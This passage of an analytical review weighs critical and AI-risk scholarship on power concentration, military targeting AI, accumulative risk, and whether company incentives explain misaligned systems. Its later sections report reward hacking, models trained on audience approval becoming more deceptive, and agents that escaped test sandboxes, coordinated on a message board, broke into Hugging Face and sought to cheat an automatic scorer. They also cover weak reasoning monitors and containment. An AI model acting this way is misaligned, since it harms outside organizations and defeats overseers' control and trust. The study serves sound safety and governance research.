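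Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when rulers don't need taxpayers, because their governments can get most of their money from an industry that employs few people. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross argues that oil wealth has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. Losing the need for taxpayers may therefore weaken democracy without always ending it. But even the richest oil monarchies need human soldiers and police, so we can't infer from their history what would happen if rulers needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers.

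How much AI will automate is uncertain. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. Critics can fairly point out that people in the field have an interest in making it seem important. In 2023 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson predicted that AI would lower many people's wages but would not create a future without work. Carvalho admires their book but criticizes it as "regular" political economy, because it covers only the likelier outcomes, which are bad but not catastrophic. Most of the critical work on AI is regular in this sense. Critical scholars could ask, as Carvalho does, what happens to workers' power if AI gets much further than they expect, without having to believe that it will.

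### When a supplier says no

Critics have also studied the ties between AI companies and armed forces. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that policymakers worry too much about whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and too little about how armies already use it for surveillance and for choosing targets. Developers train commercial models on personal data that could help an army or its enemies find and track people. Khlaaf and her colleagues suggest keeping military systems and personal data separate from commercial models. They give good reasons to think that companies and armies are becoming entangled, but we can't infer from that alone whether courts or voters could still restrain them.

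A 2026 dispute offers some evidence on this. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Its terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses within three days, and Anthropic refused. On March 3, Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

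Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking out about the use of AI, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the 2018 law covers "any person". The appeals court also found that the order was a response to the refused contract term and had nothing to do with Anthropic's public statements. It treated the department's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand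 as a harmless error.

By November, the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's decision, and the California ruling remains in force.

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot", but people can disagree about what it warns of. Some see a government punishing a company for refusing to help with surveillance and autonomous weapons, while others see an unelected private company trying to decide what an elected government may lawfully do. Anyone who worries about concentrated power has some reason to share both concerns.

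The department's reasoning is more relevant to a possible coup than who was right about the contract. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. The majority found this fear reasonable and did not require the department to show that Anthropic meant harm. An army has good reason to want equipment that works when soldiers need it, but 80,000 Hours recommends building some refusals into military AI, including principles against attacking civilians, and requiring several people to authorize extreme actions. Suppliers that have seen what happened to Anthropic now have a commercial reason to leave such refusals out.

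Hegseth asked only for lawful uses, a limit that rules out a coup. That limit helps as long as someone other than the commander can enforce it. If developers train a model to leave every legal question to its commanders, the limit won't stop a commander who breaks the law.

Competition protects ordinary customers from any one developer, but it may also make it easier for a government to get obedient AI, because the government can replace a developer that refuses an order. A head of state could build a loyal automated army from the products of a competitive industry. A few people could therefore get control of the strongest AI by buying or seizing it, as well as by dominating the market.

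The courts heard the case, and one of them ruled against the government. Critics can use the dispute as evidence that checks on military AI are under pressure, but it is not evidence that these checks would fail against someone trying to seize power. Hadshar's reasons for thinking they might fail are more speculative. AI could change the economy so fast that elections come too late to make much difference, and AI-generated propaganda could mislead voters. She also gives reasons for optimism. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and most of today's powerful people would lose out if one small group took over.

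### Making control last

Dictatorships can end when the dictator dies, allies desert, or other countries overtake them. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken each of these limits. A ruler with loyal AI would need fewer allies, and a country whose lead in AI kept growing would have less to fear from foreign rivals. A society might also become so dependent on its AI systems that it could not bear to remove them, even if nobody wanted the people who ran them to stay in charge.

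MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could preserve a ruler's wishes after his death. Religions and political institutions can last for centuries partly because people copy their scriptures and constitutions unchanged. Someone could similarly store and copy the AI systems that run a regime. But judges can reinterpret a constitution without changing its words, and an AI system loyal to a dead ruler would likewise have to decide what he would have wanted in situations he never imagined. It might also stop serving him while he was still alive.

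Critics of the AI industry have a better reason to doubt that control would last. Crawford and Joler's map of the Amazon Echo shows that a computer system needs mines, factories, power stations and people to repair it. Chips wear out, and a regime in one country would probably have to buy new ones from companies in several others. To be secure, it would have to conquer these suppliers, replace them or keep them willing to sell. Few accounts of permanent dictatorship explain how a regime would do this.

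The supply chain bottlenecks that make lasting control harder to achieve would also make a regime that controlled them harder to overthrow. If only one company can build the machines that print advanced chips, whoever commands that company can stop opponents from building a competing AI.

### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous responses. The experts rated each risk assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and again assuming that they would take practical, affordable precautions.

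| Power centralization | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe within five years, no new precautions | 18% (95% interval 12.1 to 24.8%) |
| Chance with practical precautions | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their three greatest concerns | 23.5% |

Its severity was only slightly below the highest of any risk, 3.49. As a concern it came second, after weapons and cyberattacks.

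The experts' 18% estimate for 2030 covers much more than the chance of a small group ruling everyone. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Nvidia's shareholders lost almost six times that much money in one day in January 2025, and that loss was reversible. At the other extreme, the scale's examples included a worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds are not equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

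The experts may also have overestimated the danger. They rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk. People who specialize in a risk may worry about it more than others do, and in earlier research, experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did.

Comparisons between the risks are more informative, because the experts used the same scale for all of them. They thought precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by racing between developers from about 17% to 7%, but the chance of one caused by power centralization only from 18% to 11%. Saeri and colleagues say the experts often blamed the risks that remained high on economies of scale in compute and on the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. The AI Now Institute would recognize this diagnosis, but it would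 probably be surprised that the experts gave the companies that provide computing power comparatively little responsibility for dealing with the risks.

Neither the critics nor the experts in the survey can treat concentration as already a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that someone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. They add that evidence for one part of an argument does not automatically support the rest.

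Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that a few people come to control the strongest AI, and that each of the three later steps in the chain has a 30% chance once the steps before it have happened. The chance of all four is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 2.2%. Proving that control of AI will be concentrated would raise this only to 2.7%, while evidence that doubled the chance of AI replacing soldiers and officials would raise it to 4.3%. More research on market shares would therefore change the estimate much less than research on whether rulers could do without other people.

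The later steps may also make one another more likely. Hadshar expects the different routes to power to reinforce one another. A group that no longer needed soldiers would also have less to fear from a court order or a change in public opinion. If replacing people raised the chance of each of the last two steps from 30% to 70%, the chance that all the steps happen would be about 12%.

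## How other critical approaches compare on catastrophic risk

Political economy is the critical approach that deals most directly with extreme power concentration, because its scholars study who controls the things a would-be ruler would need. Researchers on military AI deal more directly with catastrophe in general, because they study mass killing, which nobody can undo. Other critics audit AI systems for bias, study AI's damage to the environment, or question the line between people and machines. Most of their work is less directly about catastrophe.

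The table scores the five approaches on four questions. "Yes" means a leading work answers the question, whether or not the answer is right, and "partly" means the answer has a large gap.

| Approach | Describes harm at the scale of a society? | Explains why it would be hard to reverse? | Names a causal mechanism? | Identifies who could prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political economy | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
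| Bias audits | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental critique | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Military AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posthumanist theory | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

Political economists are weakest at explaining why concentrated power couldn't be reversed. Fraser describes harm to whole societies, and the AI Now Institute identifies a mechanism (the need for ever more compute) and a remedy (antitrust law). But Fraser gives no reason in her history of reform why workers couldn't force change again, and AI-risk researchers have done most of the work on the later steps from market dominance to lasting control.

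Another argument for putting political economy first is that other critics rely on it. The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that an ethical critique of AI should start with the power of the technology giants, because the pursuit of profit can blind people to discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Environmental critics also list concentrated power among the causes of the damage they study.

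### Bias audits and environmental critique

Researchers audit an AI system for bias by testing it on many people and comparing how well it serves different groups. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from about 18% to 47%.

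By industry estimates, such programs covered about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer's team found the exact cause of the bias and knew who could remove it. They worked with the program's maker on a new version that cut the bias by 84%. Patients could not recover the time they had gone without care, but hospitals could stop the harm as soon as someone noticed it. Bias audits therefore score well on mechanism and prevention but badly on reversal.

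In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) place bias in hiring and lending among individual and local risks. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people.

Environmental critics deal with harm on that scale. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) examines what happens when AI becomes part of farming, the oil industry and waste management, in addition to the electricity and water that data centers use. It describes two main mechanisms. One is the rebound effect, in which AI makes an activity cheaper and people do more of it, which can cancel out the savings. The other is path dependency, in which early choices become expensive to reverse. For example, a town that builds a gas plant to power a data center has a reason to keep burning gas for decades. Path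 dependency would make the damage hard to stop, and people might stop it too late to recover the species and fresh water already lost.

The size of AI's contribution is less certain. Schön and colleagues report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, and they cite a McKinsey forecast that data center demand will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030. If the data centers in the highest forecast ran at full power all year, they would use about 1,900 terawatt-hours, roughly 6% of the electricity the world now generates. That is a lot for one industry, but most climate change would still have other causes. AI might do more damage by helping other industries. A 2020 Greenpeace report found that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all helping oil companies extract more oil and gas. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that the systemic effects are hard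 to quantify, and their case studies rest on six interviews, which they offer as illustrations.

Environmental critics want governments to require an assessment of environmental risks before a company releases a model, and they call for a global framework to keep AI within the planet's limits. No existing institution could impose such a framework on both the United States and China, so environmental critique offers only a partial way to prevent catastrophe.

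### When smaller harms add up

Most of these harms are not catastrophes by themselves, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that they could lead to one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. In a decisive catastrophe, a single abrupt event causes one of these outcomes. The standard example is an imaginary superintelligent machine that aims to make paperclips and kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived.

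Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Faked videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, people who no longer believe official announcements resist attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

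This makes research on bias and surveillance relevant to the study of catastrophe. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, said his worries were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". On Kasirzadeh's account, that distinction is too sharp. An unfair welfare or policing system can teach people to distrust the officials they will need in an emergency. Surveillance can escalate, because citizens resist it and governments respond with more of it. Environmental damage is on Kasirzadeh's list of social risks but plays no part in the 2040 scenario. It easily could, since a country already short of water and electricity has less to spare when the grid fails.

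In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a more cautious version of the argument. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being catastrophic itself. They look for such factors in the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, which political economists also study. In 2021, for example, the Australian government proposed making platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the companies and the government reached an agreement. The dispute was not itself a catastrophe, but a government that gives way to such threats may find it harder to regulate the same companies when more is at stake.

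Historians might object that many civilizations have collapsed and humanity has recovered every time. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is a mixed example, because those connections also helped scientists in several countries develop vaccines within a year, and most economies recovered.

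A more serious objection is that the argument needs a threshold. A society might be able to absorb a shock of size 100 in a world where the worst shocks are of size 40. If AI reduces this resilience by 5 points a year, the society can still survive the worst shock after twelve years, when it has 40 points left, but the same shock would destroy it a year later, when it has 35. If the society also repairs 5 points a year, it never reaches the danger point, however many separate harms a critic can list. To know which case applies to us, we would need to know how much resilience our society has, how fast it is losing it on balance, and how large a shock to expect.

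Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to later work. The 10% in Grey and Segerie's definition specifies how bad an outcome must be, but not how much damage a society can take before that outcome follows. Without a threshold for that damage, almost any harm can count as a step toward catastrophe, and no evidence could show otherwise.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks the threshold is probably vague. She compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve, and nothing went wrong as long as a bank in trouble could borrow from the others. No single cut in reserves caused the crash. Similarly, a regulator who judges one AI system at a time will find that each adds very little risk and has clear benefits, and may approve all of them.

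Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that the total risk still passes an acceptable level at some point, even if nobody can tell when. They add that a regulator should consider that each year of AI development makes the next harder to prevent, because people come to depend on the systems they already have. This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness. We don't know exactly how much warming would melt the Greenland ice sheet either, and that is no reason to ignore the danger. But there is no agreed way to measure a society's resilience, as there is for temperature and ice. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop tests for the effects of AI, similar to those central banks have used since the financial crisis to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

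Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, also believe that small harms from AI add up, but they insist that anyone who claims this must name a specific bad outcome and examine its connection to AI. If someone becomes lonelier while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be the cause, or they may be using it because they are lonely. Some studies have found that AI companions make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. Until someone examines specific outcomes for whole societies in this way, research on bias and surveillance can explain how AI might weaken a society, but not how close any society is to collapse.

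### The case for military AI research

Posthumanist scholars question the boundary between humans and machines, and some have applied this to war, where the potential harm is large. Jones (2018), in *A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, criticizes the debate for treating killing by humans and killing by machines as opposites, when soldiers and machines already make such decisions together. This partly explains how harm could happen, because a commander who fears only fully independent robots may overlook the software that already guides soldiers. Jones writes for international lawyers, who can help change the rules of war. But when people and machines decide together, it is hard to say who should have stopped the decision, and the theory does not explain why the harm would last.

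Feminist researchers on military AI are much more concrete. Many began with lethal autonomous weapons, which *Warfare* (2026) defines as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention. Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, falls outside this definition because officers approve the strikes. Anna Provan argues in *Militarising Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that such supporting systems deserve at least as much attention, since armies use them more widely.

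Provan argues that AI targeting software led to mass death in Gaza. A former head of the Israeli army said that it once found no more than 50 targets a year there and that AI raised this to 100 a day. Officers then had little time to question the software's output, and people under pressure tend to trust a machine even when they see evidence against it. Israeli soldiers told journalists they knew that one such system, Lavender, was wrong in at least 10% of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 people it had reportedly marked, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when a marked man entered his home, so strikes often killed his family too. Officers could reportedly accept up to 15 civilian deaths for a junior militant and as many as 100 for a senior one.

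The feminist part of the analysis explains how so few checks could seem sufficient. During US drone strikes in the Obama years, officials reportedly counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless evidence cleared them after their deaths. The Israeli officers who mainly checked that a target was male needed only seconds, whereas finding out whether a man is a fighter takes much longer. The assumption that men are dangerous therefore helped the army approve strikes about as fast as its software could suggest them. Because the army struck men at home, it also killed women and children who were not the intended targets.

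Other scholars make stronger claims. *Crimes of Dispassion* compares autonomous weapons with ethnic cleansing and genocide, in which the killers also sorted people into categories and spread responsibility so widely that few of them felt it. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) describes Israel's use of AI as a form of extermination. Israel denies committing genocide, and the legal charge depends on whether people intended to destroy a group. Fast software can help carry out that intention but does not prove it existed.

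The evidence has weaknesses. As *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes, most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel says its systems make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian deaths. When Provan wrote, the official death toll in Gaza had passed 55,500, about one in forty of the people who lived there before the war. Nobody can say how many of the dead would have lived if the army had not used AI. Commanders chose the limits on civilian deaths and could have chosen the same limits without it.

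People have also killed on a far larger scale without AI. In the 1994 Rwandan genocide, killers murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, many with machetes. But the political scientist Scott Straus estimates that this took roughly 200,000 perpetrators, and the organizers had to recruit, threaten or persuade them. With enough autonomous weapons, a government might need only a few thousand people to kill as many. Ray Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, expects governments to go to war more readily when they don't have to risk their own soldiers.

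Military AI research therefore makes a stronger case than political economy on two of the four questions, scale and reversal. Its scholars study tens of thousands of deaths in a war that has already happened, while the political economists' worst case is still a forecast. The military AI scholars also don't have to show that courts or strikes would fail to reverse the harm, because deaths can't be reversed.

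The two approaches explain mechanisms about equally well. Provan explains how AI speeds up killing, and the AI Now Institute explains how companies came to control what armies want to buy. Acheson uses profits and arms races, both topics in political economy, to explain why military AI keeps spreading. Some scholars, such as Meredith Whittaker, do both kinds of work.

On prevention, researchers who study military AI can name the officer who set a limit on civilian deaths and the governments that could ban a weapon, but they disagree about what to ask for. Acheson thinks rules are not enough and wants a worldwide ban on military AI. Provan would also like armies to give it up, but in the meantime recommends more modest steps, such as reviews after each use and a ban on testing new systems in war zones. In *Il/legal War*, a chapter of *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Lucy Suchman extends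 the idea of human control beyond military operations to democratic government. However, most of the governments with the power to ban these systems are also buying them. When Provan wrote, diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention for about a decade but had no comparable forum for systems like Lavender.

Political economists are better placed to detect a takeover that involves no violence. A group could take lasting control of a country by making its government dependent on a few suppliers, and researchers who study only weapons and targets would have little reason to notice.

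## Whether company incentives explain misaligned systems

A group that wanted to rule through AI would need the AI to follow its orders. Critics of the industry usually assume it would, because they study companies that get what they want from their products. Misalignment researchers doubt it. They trace misalignment to how developers train models, while political economists would ask why developers train them that way and release them so soon. Both explanations could be right, but changing who owns AI would make it safer only if ownership is part of the cause.

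### Measurable goals and competing companies

Part of the technical explanation is that training can only adjust a model toward something measurable, which is rarely exactly what the developer wants. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from a decade earlier, in which a program learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Better scoring would stop the boat from circling, but a model whose persistence was always rewarded in training may still keep working on a task that nobody can solve.

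Political economists start with the people who decide how a model's answers are scored in training. A company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to reward answers that keep customers coming back, whether or not the answers are true. Competition also affects how long a company tests a model and when it starts selling it. On this view, flawed scoring is to be expected, and researchers need to explain why nobody caught its effects in time.

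The economist Gabor Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, combines the two explanations. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, imagines a firm that gives an amount of computing capacity, A, to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The agent diverts a part of it, b, to something that raises its score without helping the firm, such as passing a test without solving the problem. It picks the b that maximizes

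m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π is the firm's profit and f is the score. The remaining term, m, is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after losses that hit the whole economy. Such losses become more likely, and m smaller, as agents everywhere divert more.

As an invented example, suppose A is 20, each unit of useful work adds 2 to profit, and diverting one more unit of capacity adds 10/(1 + b) to the score. With no risk of loss, m is 1, and the agent diverts capacity until 10/(1 + b) = 2, so b is 4. If expected losses cut m to 0.5, useful work is worth only 1 to the agent, and b rises to 9. The risk of loss that agents create together therefore gives each of them more reason to divert capacity from useful work.

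In Pinter's model, prices counteract this. When agents leave less useful work for the firms, the firms hire fewer people, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. However, each owner considers the shared risk when deciding how much AI to install but ignores how much its own agents add to it, so the owners together may install too much. In Pinter's example with two industries, owners install too little AI in one of them. To estimate real magnitudes, he asked AI models for plausible values, which implied fairly little diversion for now, but this is weak evidence, as he more or less admits. Because the model assumes that agents pursue the wrong score, it can show how markets make misalignment better or worse but not that markets cause it.

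### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for a more direct link. They had two small open-weight models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another AI model simulated an audience of 20 different people and chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the two small models on the winning versions, and used a separate model to check for five kinds of content they considered harmful, such as false claims about a product.

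The trained models produced more harmful content than their originals in 18 of 20 comparisons. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Real people also preferred the trained models' pitches in 520 of 925 cases.

Under one training method, a model became barely more persuasive as a seller, yet its rate of false claims rose by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4%. Commercial success therefore explains little of the increase. El and Zou didn't train models to persuade people for noncommercial reasons. A health ministry that trained a model to win over people who distrust vaccines might get the same exaggerations. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding an audience's approval is risky, but it doesn't show that the risk is smaller when nobody is selling anything.

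Competition between AI companies could help users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows mathematically that someone who consults several AI models, each biased toward its maker's interests, can sometimes do as well as with one perfectly aligned model, provided some mix of the makers' goals comes close to the user's own. For example, if two rival companies' models favor different brands of medicine, a patient can learn about each brand from the model that favors the other. This benefit disappears if every company wants the same wrong thing, such as more of the user's time. The result also covers only users, so it offers little to other people whom an AI agent harms.

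Critics of the industry object that too few companies control AI, but if competition makes those companies careless, a monopoly ought to be more careful. The critics could answer that the present market has the drawbacks of both, since a handful of companies are racing to dominate it. In Pinter's model, a single AI controller that directs the agents of many firms takes more account of the shared losses but also gains from pushing down wages, so concentrating control can increase or reduce diversion.

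### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents left one another messages on one of OpenAI's internal systems, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. There they gained control of several servers and obtained some private data.

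At OpenAI's request, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research examined what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Redwood's chief scientist, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of a model that OpenAI used only for internal research.

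*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explains that within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks. Investigators read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The most common motive in it was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make it accept answers obtained by cheating. Early news reports had suggested instead that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI, its scorer never checked how an agent got an answer, so the attack could not have improved any scores.

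Nobody at OpenAI had asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. The attack peaked from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

### Training, containment and haste

OpenAI's account makes a strong case that training was part of the cause. In one run that helped produce the research model, the agents increasingly probed off-limits systems and hidden files, and the training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI also believes that teaching some agents to work in teams led others to do so when they should have worked alone. The agents' persistence mattered too, since 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

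OpenAI's evidence is mostly correlational, and it comes from the company itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to remove parts of the training data and test whether a model still behaves the same way. Those tests would provide much better evidence, but they would require far more access than METR and Redwood had.

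The failures of containment are easier to see. OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning and raises an alarm, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that ChatGPT's safeguards could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. These estimates are probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

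OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one team at the company saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the system they were using. The people who repaired it did not realize what the messages meant and accidentally wiped the message board, and the tests started again.

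The number of agents made containment harder. If each agent independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 would succeed is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. Once the agents could exchange messages, any agent that found a way out could share it with all the others.

Commercial haste is the cause that matters most to political economists, but it has the least evidence. OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model, so a launch date doesn't explain why the monitoring was off. The company may still have been in a hurry to see what the model could do, and monitoring takes compute that researchers want for other things. But nobody has published a memo or witness statement saying that OpenAI skipped monitoring to save time or money. METR and Redwood could not look for such evidence, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness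 of its safeguards. A company that decides what investigators may examine can keep its motives out of the report, even unintentionally.

Economic incentives may also explain weak containment, since a company has less reason to pay for a strong sandbox if someone else suffers when it breaks. McGill University's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026) reports the view of Simon Blanchette, who teaches there, that safety tests can transfer risk to people who never agreed to take part. That explanation fits the harm to Hugging Face, but the same agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had its own interest in preventing that, so some of the failure looks like ordinary carelessness.

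On July 30, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to the phrase "going rogue", telling the BBC that Anthropic's agents were doing just what people had told them to do (Fortune, 2026). If so, Anthropic's main failure was in containment. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI made similar mistakes within a few months, which could mean that they were under the same pressure or that they used the same methods.

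### A withdrawn pledge and several pauses

The best evidence for the political-economic explanation is a change in Anthropic's rules. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, which made its caution depend on its rivals. By Epoch AI's count, the lead in AI has recently changed about every seven weeks, so a company could go a long time without a significant lead.

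But the companies did pause some work that summer. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the new models it meant to release. It also moved staff to security and alignment and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. OpenAI writes that this came at significant cost and delayed its research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

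On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training again got around the limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

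These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. Giving up a finished product is expensive. Anthropic also suspended some training even though it could have used its new policy as an excuse to continue.

Yet the summer pauses came only after the companies' models had broken into other organizations, when the public was watching and doing nothing would have looked terrible. The pauses covered part of the companies' work, and OpenAI began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, less than a week after it restarted the big run. Two rivals that slow down at about the same time also lose little to each other. Competition seems to weaken companies' precautions more than their response once something has gone wrong. The shelved release is a partial exception, since OpenAI acted on internal tests before the public had the model. Learning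 from accidents is a reasonable policy only when people can repair the harm.

### Are corporations already misaligned machines?

Some writers think corporations are a form of misaligned AI that has existed for centuries. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and destroys civilization to grow more of them. Chiang observes that start-ups also try to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors, and he concludes that technology executives have imagined "a devil in their own image". The novelist Charles Stross similarly described corporations as slow AIs in a December 2017 talk, *Dude, You Broke the Future!*

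The American bank Wells Fargo is a good example of what they had in mind. Its managers wanted loyal customers, so they set sales staff targets for the number of accounts each customer had. To meet the targets, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may never have authorized. This was reward hacking by people rather than software. Not all employees went along, and some reported what was happening, much as some of the agents at OpenAI refused to join the attack.

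The comparison shows that a bad measure can corrupt any organization that pursues it hard enough, and makes it less surprising that a company under pressure to hit its own targets would train a model on bad ones. But Chiang goes further and treats the fear of superintelligent AI as executives projecting their own behavior. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replies that fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, yet nobody concludes that people will never build one. Executives may well fear AI because it reminds them of themselves, but AI could still be dangerous.

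Corporations also differ from AI systems in that they consist of people. Employees of Wells Fargo could resign or talk to reporters, and regulators could fine the bank and ban its former chief executive from banking. The fraud took thousands of people several years, while the attack on Hugging Face took a few days and was carried out mostly by copies of the same model. But OpenAI could read what its agents had written, stop them all and restrict access to the model's parameters, which no regulator can do to a bank's staff. Rules that work for corporations therefore may not work for AI, though AI may be governable by some rules that would be impossible to apply to corporations.

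### Would a public laboratory do better?

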